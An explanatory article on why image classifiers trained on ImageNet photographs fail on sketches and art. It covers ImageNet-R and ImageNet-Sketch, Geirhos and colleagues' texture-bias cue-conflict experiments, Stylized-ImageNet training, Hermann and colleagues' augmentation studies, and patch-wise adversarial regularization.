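# ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the texture-versus-shape account of why image classifiers fail on drawings and art

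## ImageNet classifiers, changed test images and the texture account

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are sets of test images for image classifiers, programs that assign each image to one class from a fixed list. ImageNet-Sketch consists of sketches. ImageNet-R also includes paintings, toys, tattoos, embroidery and other renditions, meaning any depictions of objects other than ordinary photographs. Classifiers trained on photographs do badly on both. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues found that a standard network misclassifies about 8% of photographs and about 64% of renditions of the same kinds of object. One well-known explanation is that such networks learn to recognise textures, such as fur, and that a drawing of a cat keeps the outline but loses the fur. This explanation is hard to test because a drawing differs from a photograph in many ways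 at once.

### ImageNet and its rule against drawings

ImageNet is a database of labelled images whose construction began in 2007. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, which its builders took from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. Most research on classifiers uses a smaller part, now known as ImageNet-1K, which was the dataset for an annual competition. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that it has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with 732 to 1,300 images per class, and 50,000 validation images for measuring accuracy. Many of the classes are more specific than everyday words, including 120 breeds of dog.

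ImageNet's builders collected candidate images by searching for each category's name on several image search engines, in English and other languages. They then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to confirm that each image showed the right thing. Deng (2012) describes this process in the dissertation *Large Scale Visual Recognition*. Several people voted on each image, and harder categories needed more votes, so confirming a Burmese cat took more agreement than confirming a cat. The instructions encouraged annotators to accept objects that were partly hidden or in cluttered scenes, so that the images would be varied.

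ImageNet's variety was limited to photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues quote the instruction to annotators as "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." The closest thing to a stated reason is the purpose of the competition, which Russakovsky and colleagues describe as estimating "the content of photographs" for retrieval and automatic annotation. *LSUN* (2015), which describes another large image dataset, says more directly that annotators rejected cartoons and computer-generated pictures because the dataset was meant to contain natural images. The most likely reason for ImageNet's rule is therefore that drawings were outside the project's scope.

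The rule did not keep out every rendition. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that a handful of classes have many of them, such as triceratops, which is extinct. But for most classes, the ImageNet-1K training set contains hardly any drawings or paintings, which complicates almost every experiment on the subject.

### What ResNet-50 computes, and how to count its errors

Most of the experiments use ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers and about 25.5 million adjustable numbers, or weights. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across an image. At each position it multiplies the values under the grid by the weights and adds up the results, so the output is high wherever the image matches the pattern in the grid. The first layer applies these grids to the pixels and can pick out edges or patches of colour. Each later layer applies its own grids to the previous layer's outputs,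 so it responds to more complicated patterns over larger areas. In a ResNet, groups of layers add their output to their input instead of replacing it, which makes a deep network easier to train.

After the last convolution, the network has 2,048 numbers for each position on a coarse grid over the image. It averages each number across positions to get 2,048 numbers for the whole image, then computes a score for each of the 1,000 classes as a weighted sum of these averages. A final step turns the scores into probabilities. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct class.

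This procedure doesn't specify which property of an object the network should use, so the network can use any pattern that helps to tell the classes apart in the training photographs. Brendel and Bethge (2019) found in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* that networks closely related to ResNet-50 often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background. The fingers, which are part of neither the fish's texture nor its shape, helped because anglers like to hold up their catch for the camera.

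Top-1 error is the percentage of test images for which the highest-scoring class is wrong. Top-5 error counts a mistake only if the correct class is not among the five highest-scoring classes. A standard ResNet-50 has a top-1 error of 23.87% on the ImageNet validation images. The 8% given above is lower because it covers only 200 of the classes, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose partly to avoid near-identical pairs such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers.

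*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning top-5 error in the ImageNet competition fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, when a ResNet won, and to 2.25% in 2017. A trained person's error is roughly 5%. But the competition tested classifiers on photographs collected through the same process as the training photographs.

### Distribution shift, the gap and effective robustness

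A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on. Suppose 90% of the training photographs of mugs show a mug on a table, and 90% of the test photographs show one in a dishwasher. A network that relied on tables to recognize mugs would fail, even though the mugs are the same. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) distinguish natural shifts, which use unmodified images, from synthetic ones, which researchers produce by altering images, such as by adding noise. Renditions count as natural in this sense because artists and toymakers made them for their own purposes.

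The simplest measure of how much the changed images hurt a classifier is the gap, which is its error on the shifted test set minus its error on the ordinary one. If a model errs on 10% of ordinary photographs and 40% of the shifted images, the gap is 30 percentage points. But the gap can shrink even when the model gets worse. If retraining raises these error rates to 30% and 45%, the gap halves to 15 points.

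Accuracy on the shifted images alone can mislead too, because models that do better on ordinary photographs tend to do better on shifted ones as well. Taori and colleagues therefore ask whether a model does better than its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. They took 78 standard models, plotted the shifted accuracy of each against its ordinary accuracy, and fitted a curve (a straight line, once both axes are suitably rescaled). Effective robustness is the height of a model above that curve:

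ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test set, acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted test set, and β(acc₁(f)) is the accuracy on the shifted set that the curve gives for a standard model with the same accuracy as f on the ordinary set.

Suppose the curve passes through 40% shifted accuracy at 75% ordinary accuracy, and through 46% at 80%. A researcher changes how a model is trained, which raises its ordinary accuracy from 75% to 80% and its shifted accuracy from 40% to 50%. Any standard model would have gained 6 of those 10 points of shifted accuracy by reaching 80%, so the effective robustness is 4 points. Taori and colleagues call the full 10-point rise relative robustness, and want a useful method to score above zero on both measures. Otherwise a method could lift a model above the curve while lowering its accuracy on both test sets.

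### Texture and shape

Most of the literature takes its definitions of texture and shape from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). A texture is an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as a patch of fur. A picture filled with many bottles side by side also counts as a texture, but a single bottle does not. Shape is the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. It includes both the silhouette, or outer boundary, and the lines inside it, such as the edge of a folded wing.

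Shape can also be divided into global shape, the overall arrangement of an object, and local shape, the contours of its small parts. In a photograph of an elephant, the wrinkled skin is texture, the outline of an eye is local shape, and the arrangement of trunk, body and legs is global shape. Cutting the photograph into small squares and shuffling them destroys the global shape but leaves the skin and most of the eye. Replacing the skin with tartan removes the texture and leaves both kinds of shape. A shuffling experiment alone therefore cannot show that a network depends on texture, because the network may be using local shape. The many-bottles case makes texture and shape even harder to separate, because each bottle in that "texture" has its own contour.

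### Older evidence from people and from networks

Biederman (1987) observed that people can recognise an object from a simplified line drawing, without a full-coloured, textured image. Hendrycks and colleagues make a stronger claim, citing a 1988 experiment by Biederman and Ginny Ju, that people recognise line drawings as quickly and accurately as photographs.

That stronger claim is less certain. *Color improves object recognition in normal and low vision* (1993) raises the possibility that the colour photographs in the 1988 experiment were at a disadvantage because edges are harder to extract from a photograph than from a drawing. Salmon, Matheson and McMullen (2014), in *Photographs of manipulable objects are named more quickly than the same objects*, had 46 people name 222 objects as photographs and as line drawings. They named objects that can be grasped and used with one hand faster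 from photographs, but the format made no difference for other objects. *Examining the influence of picture format on children’s naming responses* summarises further studies of adults in which colour and photographic detail made naming quicker, and in one case more accurate. However, Yao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing the roles of edge, color, and other surface information*, recorded electrical activity in the brain and found that the edges in a line drawing carry enough information to distinguish broad kinds of scene. Surface detail therefore often helps people somewhat, but the comparison with networks requires only that people still recognise the drawing.

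Earlier findings were mixed on whether networks rely on shape or texture. Geirhos and colleagues describe a common view that early layers detect edges, later layers combine them into parts such as wheels, and the last layers recognise the car. They support this view with visualisations in which later layers respond to object parts, and with a study which found that a network, like children, classifies objects more by shape than by colour.

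Brendel and Bethge found striking evidence against that view. They used an algorithm that synthesises a new image with the same local patterns as a photograph, but in a scrambled layout. People found many of the results very hard to recognise, but the accuracy of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, dropped only from 90.1% on the originals to 79.4% on the scrambled versions. Brendel and Bethge also built BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 that computes class scores separately for each small patch of the image and averages them, so the arrangement of the patches cannot affect the answer. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the image's area, BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% on ImageNet, compared with about 93% for the standard ResNet-50.

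A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without using global shape, but this does not show that ResNet-50 ignores it. The scrambling algorithm does not work for ResNets, for reasons that Brendel and Bethge say nobody fully understands, and in their other tests the deeper networks combined information from distant parts of the image more than VGG-16 did. Small patches can also contain more than texture. Those that most influenced BagNet's classifications often included eyes, legs or beaks, which are local shapes.

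### The texture account and its main rival

The texture account says that classifiers fail on renditions because they rely on texture, which renditions change, rather than on shape, which renditions keep. It is really four claims, and an experiment can support one of them while leaving the others open:

1. Classifiers rely on texture more than on shape.
2. Renditions change the texture of an object and keep its shape.
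3. Classifiers fail on renditions because the first two claims are true.
4. Making a classifier rely less on texture therefore reduces its failures on renditions.

The texture hypothesis of Geirhos and colleagues is essentially claim 1, with "shape" meaning global shape. Their experiments made the finding that networks favour texture widely known. Hendrycks and colleagues use "Texture Bias hypothesis" for the larger idea that networks favour texture and that this preference harms robustness, which adds claim 3.

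Claim 2 holds better for some renditions than for others. A careful pencil study of a dog preserves the dog's contours, but a cartoon dog may have a head as large as its body, and an origami dog has straight folds where the animal has curves. If a network fails on the cartoon, distorted shape may be part of the reason. Claim 3 can be false even if claims 1 and 2 are true, since renditions also tend to differ from photographs in colour, background and amount of detail. Confirming claim 4 would not quite prove claim 3, because a training method that weakens the reliance on texture usually changes other things about the network, and one of those could be responsible for the improvement.

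The main rival to the texture account is that networks fail on drawings and art because their training included hardly any such images, regardless of which cue is missing. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged this problem when their networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings. They noted that networks generally perform badly after a large change in image statistics, and that these networks had not been trained on sketches. Taori and colleagues provide some indirect support for the rival explanation. Among the 204 models they tested, training on larger and more varied data was the only intervention that improved robustness to several natural shifts, and even that did not always work. None of those shifts consisted of renditions, so the result does not settle whether unfamiliarity explains the failures on drawings and art.

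ImageNet's rule against drawings made renditions unfamiliar to classifiers trained on it, but renditions also lack photographic texture, so the unfamiliarity and texture accounts both predict high error on them. To separate the two, researchers have to vary one factor and hold the other fixed. They can weaken a network's reliance on texture without training it on any renditions, and if errors on renditions then fall, that supports the texture account. Or they can add drawings and paintings to the training data. If errors then fall while the network still favours texture in photographs, that supports the unfamiliarity account. The first kind of experiment is difficult because researchers usually weaken reliance on texture by training on altered images, some of which look much like paintings.

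## The cue-conflict experiment and Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues first tested whether classifiers need texture by removing it from images. They collected 160 colour photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle, airplane and oven. They made three altered versions of each photograph: a greyscale copy, which keeps both texture and shape; a silhouette, which shows the object in solid black; and an edge drawing, in which an algorithm marks the places where brightness changes sharply. Another 48 images showed only texture, either a surface such as elephant skin or many copies of the same object, such as a shop display of clocks.

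People and four networks trained on ImageNet (ResNet-50, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet) classified these images. The people chose among 16 categories and the networks among 1,000 classes, so the researchers merged the networks' classes into the same 16 categories. For example, "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

People and the four networks recognised nearly all of the photographs, greyscale copies and texture images. The networks did so well partly because the researchers had replaced any photograph or texture image that one of them got wrong. The networks were much less accurate than people on silhouettes, and the gap was even larger on edge drawings.

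Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that unfamiliarity, rather than missing texture, could explain these failures. The greyscale result doesn't rule this out, since a greyscale photograph differs from a colour one far less than an edge drawing does. They therefore wanted test images that kept the statistics of natural images but combined the texture of one class with the shape of another.

### Combining the shape of one object with the texture of another

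They made these images with a version of style transfer that keeps the layout of a content image and copies the colours and textures of a style image. Huang and Belongie describe how it works in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017). A network that can already classify photographs converts both images into features, meaning the outputs of its layers. The algorithm then gradually adjusts a third image to bring its features closer to those of the content image and its feature statistics closer to those of the style image. These statistics record which features tend to occur together, but not where in the image they occur, so they capture a texture and ignore its layout.

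With a photograph of a cat as content and elephant skin as style, the result is a cat-shaped figure covered in grey wrinkles. Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. In 80 of them the shape and texture belong to the same category, so there is no conflict, and the researchers left these out when measuring bias. (The copy distributed with TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning, includes all 1,280.)

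It made sense to use only source images that every network classified correctly, because if a network cannot recognise elephant skin by itself, its answer for an elephant-skinned cat is little evidence of which cue it favours. However, this check was stricter for texture than for shape. The texture images contained only texture, whereas the photographs of objects contained both shape and the object's own texture. The networks had therefore not shown that they could identify each shape without its usual texture, and their poor results on silhouettes suggest that they often could not. A texture answer could mean that the network recognised both cues and gave more weight to texture, or that it could recognise only the texture.

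### How people and networks answered

Across nine experiments, Geirhos and colleagues recorded 48,560 answers from 97 people, each of whom took part in only one experiment. In the main conflict experiment, ten people sat in a dark cabin and each classified all 1,280 images in about 47 minutes. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds (the main text gives 300, but only 200 fits the total trial length in the appendix). A noise pattern followed to limit further processing in the brain, because the four networks process an image in a single forward pass. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. In the instructions, the researchers did not mention shape or texture and told participants that no answer was right or wrong.

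The measure of interest is the shape bias:

shape bias = S / (S + T)

Here S is the number of conflict images for which the answer matches the shape, and T is the number for which it matches the texture. For example, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained a ResNet-50 for *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. It gave the shape category for 11.7% of the images and the texture category for 48.4%, so its shape bias is 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%.

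For the other 39.9% of images, the network's answer matched neither cue, and the formula ignores these. A network that got the shape right for 1% of the images and the texture right for 4% would have almost the same shape bias, 20%, although it could hardly classify the images. The formula measures how often the network chooses the shape when its answer matches one of the two cues. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) later disputed that this reveals what a network relies on, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*.

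People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four networks gave the texture answer more often than the shape answer, while people almost never gave the texture answer. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar preference for texture in deeper, wider and more compact networks, and in one trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs.

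The difference between people and networks is much more certain than the ranking of the networks. Hermann and colleagues report that when Geirhos's group repeated the test with versions of the networks from another software library, AlexNet's shape bias fell from 42.9% to 25.3%, VGG-16's fell from 17.2% to 9.2%, and ResNet-50's did not change.

Instructions made little difference to people's answers. A second group of ten, told to ignore texture and report the shape, answered almost exactly like the first. A third group, told to ignore shape and report the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias. When Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the third group's answers, they found that people had named the texture correctly for only 14.2% of the images, compared with 6.25% for guessing. People had recognised nearly all of the texture images when those were shown on their own. Either the shape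 was hard to ignore or style transfer had made the textures harder to recognise, so the figure of 95.9% may not reflect preference alone.

Style transfer could also have produced the result in another way. Hermann and colleagues point out that the algorithm uses features from a network trained on ImageNet, so the images are not independent of the networks under test. The textures it copies well may be ones that such networks recognise easily. Geirhos and colleagues ran a control without style transfer, in which they cut texture images into the outlines of other objects. People again mostly classified by shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker. The researchers found these images harder to interpret because they separate shape from texture less cleanly.

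Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) independently ran a similar test in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filling silhouettes with the surfaces of other objects. Shape had some influence on how a network classified man-made objects but little or none on how it classified animals. A later paper from the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, gives the example of a teapot with a golf ball's surface, which networks classified by texture.

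In Baker and colleagues' study, the glass figurines are most relevant to renditions, because a glass animal keeps an animal's form but has no fur. The networks they tested could not classify the figurines. The networks also failed on outlines, though they recognised some silhouettes. The researchers proposed from these results that networks have access to local shape but not global shape. The failure on figurines fits the texture account, but figurines, like the edge drawings, are also unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet.

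*Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which found that a network favours shape over colour, also used the term "shape bias". Its finding does not conflict with the cue-conflict result, since a network can favour shape over colour and texture over shape.

### Training on stylised photographs

If networks learn texture because texture is enough to classify ImageNet, then making texture useless for the task should force them to learn something else. Geirhos and colleagues therefore re-rendered all of ImageNet in the styles of paintings. The first style-transfer method can take minutes per image, too slow for more than a million images, so they switched to Huang and Belongie's adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), which is nearly a thousand times faster. Because the training images and the conflict images were then made by different methods, a network could not do well on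 the conflict images merely by learning one algorithm's artifacts.

AdaIN passes the photograph and the painting through the first few layers of VGG-19, a network much like VGG-16. At that point each image has become a stack of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one pattern, such as a certain brushstroke, appears at each position. For each channel, the method computes

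AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

where x is the photograph's channel, y is the painting's, μ is the average across positions and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose a channel has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the photograph, and an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 in the painting. A position with the value 4 lies two standard deviations above the photograph's average, so it becomes 5 + 2 × 3 = 11, which is two standard deviations above the painting's average. The strongest positions in the photograph remain the strongest, so the layout survives, while the overall level and spread of each pattern now match the painting. A second network, which Huang and Belongie trained on about 80,000 photographs and a similar number of paintings, converts the result back into an image.

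To make Stylized-ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues applied style transfer once to every ImageNet image, at full strength, with a style chosen at random from 79,434 paintings. Because the choice of painting did not depend on the image's class, the new colours and brushwork gave no clue to that class. In *Stylized ImageNet*, the guide to their code, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues describe global shapes as "(more or less) intact" after stylisation. Small details are less well preserved, so stylisation removes some local shape along with the texture.

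They used BagNets, Brendel and Bethge's patch-based networks, to check that local information was no longer enough to classify the images. A BagNet replaces most of ResNet-50's 3-by-3 convolutions with 1-by-1 convolutions, which cannot combine neighbouring positions. This limits each patch to 33, 17 or 9 pixels across. The table gives top-5 accuracy for networks trained and tested on the same dataset.

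| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 10.0% |

A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels comes within 23 points of ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs but falls 69 points behind on stylised images, so ResNet-50 must be combining information over larger areas when it classifies stylised images. Local patches still keep a good deal of useful information, since BagNet-33, which is limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels, reaches 48.9% on stylised images across 1,000 classes. The larger areas that ResNet-50 uses could also be parts of an object rather than its whole outline.

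A ResNet-50 trained only on ordinary ImageNet had a top-5 accuracy of 16.4% on stylised images. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, ResNet-50 reached 82.6% on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues take this as a sign that shape-based features generalise well. However, they started the stylised training from weights learned on ordinary ImageNet, so this network had already learned from photographs.

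Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, which is strong evidence that the preference for texture is not a fixed property of the architecture. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) reports that networks with a higher shape bias make errors more like people's on cue-conflict images. The agreement was still low, at 0.195 or less on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

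Stylised training also makes painted images more familiar to a network, which complicates the interpretation of its score on ImageNet-R.

### Accuracy, robustness and Shape-ResNet

Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 in three new ways: on stylised images alone, on stylised and ordinary images together, and on both together, then on ordinary images alone. They named the third network Shape-ResNet. They measured robustness on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 types of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog. The score is an average over these types, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

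| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13% | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 60.18% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59% | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary (Shape-ResNet) | 76.72% | 73.8 |

The benefits in the table come from different networks. The network with a shape bias of 81% was 16 points less accurate than the standard network on ordinary photographs and did slightly worse on corrupted ones. Joint training lowered corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3. Only Shape-ResNet beat the standard network's accuracy on ordinary photographs, by just 0.59 points.

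Shape-ResNet's name is misleading, because its shape bias is 20.5%, almost the same as a standard ResNet-50's, according to *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). The final round of training on ordinary photographs evidently restored the preference for texture. A stronger shape bias therefore cannot explain Shape-ResNet's higher accuracy. The network may have kept some useful features from the stylised images, or it may have gained from longer training. Geirhos and colleagues did not compare it with a standard network given the same extra training on ordinary photographs. The same reservation applies to its better results at locating objects in images, where its score on a standard test rose from 70.7 to 75.1. The network trained only on stylised images scored 70.6, so a strong shape bias did not help there either.

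Training on stylised and ordinary images together gives stronger evidence that stylised images help. It lowered the error for 13 of the 15 types of corruption, none of which appeared in the training data. The error rose slightly for the other two, zoom blur and changes in brightness.

Blur was a much larger problem for the network trained on stylised images alone. Its error rose from 74.7 to 88.8 for defocus blur and from 79.9 to 90.9 for zoom blur, while its errors for the three types of noise fell by 8 to 11 points. In separate tests with several kinds of noise, filtering and distortion, Geirhos and colleagues found that this network was more robust than the standard one to almost everything except blur, and was often close to human accuracy. They suggest that the network came to depend on sharp edges because paintings contain many fine, sharp details. If so, learning shape made the network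 less sensitive to changes in surfaces but more sensitive to anything that softens contours.

### Where the preference for texture comes from

Stylised training shows that different data can change a network's bias, but not which part of ordinary training creates the preference for texture. Hermann and colleagues first asked whether networks find shape harder to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images with conflicting cues, using shape as the correct answer in one version and texture in another. The cleanest of their three datasets consisted of large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of Fs. The large letter counts as shape and the small ones as texture, and the two differ only in size. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training time for the large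 letter, so the networks can learn global shape when the task requires it.

Hermann and colleagues next looked at random cropping, a standard augmentation that enlarges a randomly chosen part of each training image to full size. The crop can be as small as 8% of the image, so it might show a patch of a dog's coat without its outline, which would make texture the more dependable cue. When they used a fixed central crop instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and it also rose in the three other networks they tried. But ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

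Other augmentations increase shape bias instead. Adding random noise to half of the training images raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 30.7%, colour distortion raised it to 25.8%, and blur to 25.2%. Rotating images by quarter turns made no difference. The effects add up, as the next table shows. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it, and all accuracies are top-1.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy |
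|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + augmentations applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

This is close to the experiment needed to test the texture account. None of these changes adds renditions or imitation paintings to the training data, yet the network comes to favour shape and classifies more sketches correctly. Hermann and colleagues conclude that reducing the preference for texture goes along with better accuracy on sketches.

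The individual rows fit that conclusion less well. Colour distortion alone accounts for 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches, but for only about 6 of the 43 points gained in shape bias. Between the fourth row and the last, shape bias rises by another 26 points, but accuracy on sketches rises by less than one. Accuracy on ordinary photographs falls by almost 5 points over the same rows, which would normally pull down accuracy on sketches too, so the later changes may still have increased effective robustness. Colour distortion sometimes removes colour altogether, and most sketches have little or none, so the large early gain may have come simply from training on images that looked more like sketches in that respect.

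ImageNet's labels may also cause texture bias, because many of its dog breeds have similar shapes and a network may need texture to tell them apart. To test this, Hermann and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with networks that had learned their features without class labels. They froze the convolutional layers of each and trained only the final layers to name ImageNet classes. The standard network had a shape bias of 21.9%. One that had learned to tell how far an image had been rotated reached 32.3%, and one trained with SimCLR, which teaches a network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image, reached 37.0%. A different method based on altered copies lowered the shape bias to 14.4%. The training objective therefore affects shape bias, but none of the objectives produced a network that favoured shape. SimCLR's gain seems to come mainly from the way it alters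 images (its augmentations), because a network trained with ordinary labels and the same augmentations had a shape bias of 40.4%.

Architecture also had modest effects. Hermann and colleagues trained 16 accurate ImageNet models with the same settings, and the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system had shape biases from 14.9% to 36.7%, no higher than other networks. Replacing the convolutions in ResNet-50 with attention, which combines information from different positions according to their content, gave a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a matching convolutional network.

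Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, disagrees with the conclusion that data matters most. Kayyam argues that convolutional networks favour texture because each convolution covers only a small area and because pooling, which merges neighbouring positions, discards spatial relationships. On this view, more data or augmentation changes a network's answers but not the underlying mechanism. In the supporting experiment, Kayyam trained networks on tiny images of striped squares and dotted circles, where either shape or texture was enough to identify the class. When Kayyam swapped the textures after training, the networks classified the images by texture.

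The two sets of results are compatible, because Hermann and colleagues tested whether networks can learn shape when only shape gives the right answer, while Kayyam tested which cue they learn when both do. ImageNet resembles the second situation, since most photographs of cats show both a cat's outline and its fur. But Kayyam's experiment is weaker evidence that convolution in particular causes the preference for texture, because the networks that did better with texture alone than with shape alone included one with no convolutions. A simpler explanation is that stripes are visible in every small patch of a striped square, whereas recognising the square requires most of its outline. Whatever the mechanism, augmentation did produce a ResNet-50 that favoured shape on the conflict images.

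### Whether a texture-biased network still represents shape

A network that labels an elephant-skinned cat "elephant" may have failed to detect the cat's shape, or it may have detected the shape but given it little weight. To distinguish these possibilities, Hermann and colleagues froze the weights of AlexNet and ResNet-50 after ordinary ImageNet training and recorded the outputs of their later layers for the conflict images. They then trained a linear classifier to identify either the shape or the texture from those outputs. Random guessing would give 6.25% accuracy.

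At the end of AlexNet's convolutional layers, the classifier identified the shape for 77.9% of images and the texture for 65.6%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Both networks therefore contained far more information about shape than their answers showed. Accuracy for shape dropped in later layers. In ResNet-50, it dropped when the network averaged each feature across the image, which discards information about where things are.

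The linear classifier was trained on conflict images with the shape as the correct answer, so its success shows that the network encodes shape information but not that it uses this information for ordinary photographs. Still, a similar result with backgrounds suggests that the final layer often determines which information affects the prediction. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* describes a ResNet-50 trained to tell waterbirds from land birds on images in which 95% of the birds appeared against their usual background. Its accuracy was 73.8% on the worst-affected combination of bird and background. When the researchers replaced the background with plain grey, accuracy for the harder type of bird was 93.7%, so the network had learned to recognise the birds even though the background often had more influence on its predictions. Retraining only the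 last layer, on data balanced across birds and backgrounds, recovered most of that ability.

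## How ImageNet-Sketch was assembled and what it showed

Hermann and colleagues took their sketches from ImageNet-Sketch. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced that dataset in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* to test a training method that discourages a network from relying on small patches of an image. Their motivating example is a network that could tell sea turtles from tortoises by the surrounding water.

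### Collecting the sketches

Earlier sets of sketches had far fewer classes than ImageNet: 7 in PACS, 125 in Sketchy and 345 in Quick, Draw!. Wang and colleagues wanted a set with the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet-1K and as many images as its validation set. For each class, they searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, restricted the results to black and white, and took 100 images. They then deleted by hand any images that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. They aimed for 50 images per class and added flipped and rotated copies where fewer remained. Hendrycks and colleagues later reused some of the drawings in ImageNet-R.

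Wang and colleagues give the total as 50,000 images, but the copy distributed with TensorFlow contains 50,889. Their original results also imply a larger total, because they report that AlexNet classified 6,123 images correctly, or 12.04%, and 6,123 is 12.04% of about 50,855. Some classes must therefore have more than 50 images. The excess is less than 2%, too small to matter for most comparisons.

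ImageNet-Sketch includes flipped and rotated copies of drawings, so it contains fewer independent tests than its size suggests. A network that misclassifies a drawing will probably misclassify its mirror image too. Wang and colleagues don't report how many copies there are. Rotation adds another difference from ordinary photographs, which usually show objects the right way up.

The search terms were another possible source of error. The class list in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet-Sketch* places "kite" among the birds of prey, but a search for "sketch of kite" is likely to return toys. "Crane" appears twice, once for the bird and once for the machine. The accuracy of the labels therefore depends on the manual cleaning, and Wang and colleagues don't say how many people checked each image. Several people voted on each photograph in ImageNet, yet *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's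 Favourite Dataset* (2024) documents wrong labels, ambiguous images and exact duplicates shared by the training and validation sets. ImageNet-Sketch does not seem to have had a comparable audit, so nobody knows how many of its labels are wrong.

### Patch-wise adversarial regularization

Wang and colleagues wanted to test a method called patch-wise adversarial regularization (PAR). Each position in the output of a network's first layer represents one small patch of the image, which in AlexNet is 11 by 11 pixels. If a simple classifier can identify the object from one position, the later layers can too, so they have less need to combine patches into a whole.

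PAR adds a patch classifier that predicts the object's class from the first layer's output at each position separately. This classifier uses the same weights at every position, so it can detect a revealing pattern anywhere in the image. While the patch classifier learns to identify the object, the first layer learns to produce outputs that make the patch classifier fail. The full network must still classify the whole image correctly, so it has to find information that only appears when it combines several patches.

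In symbols, the network minimises

L(f(g(x)), y) − (λ/n) Σᵢ L(h(g(x)ᵢ), y)

while the patch classifier minimises

(λ/n) Σᵢ L(h(g(x)ᵢ), y)

Here x is the image, y is its correct class, g is the first layer, f is the rest of the network, and h is the patch classifier. The first layer's output has n positions, and g(x)ᵢ is the output at position i. The loss L is high when a classifier gives the correct class a low probability. Both expressions contain the same average patch loss, but the first subtracts it, so the network is trained to make the patch classifier do badly. The number λ sets how much this matters compared with classifying the whole image.

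The usual loss is about 6.9 for a patch classifier that assigns equal probability to 1,000 classes. Suppose the classifier has learned enough from the patches to reduce this to 5.9, and λ is 0.1. If the first layer makes the patches uninformative again, the network's total loss falls by 0.1. Removing the local information during training therefore lowers the total as long as it raises the loss on whole images by less than 0.1.

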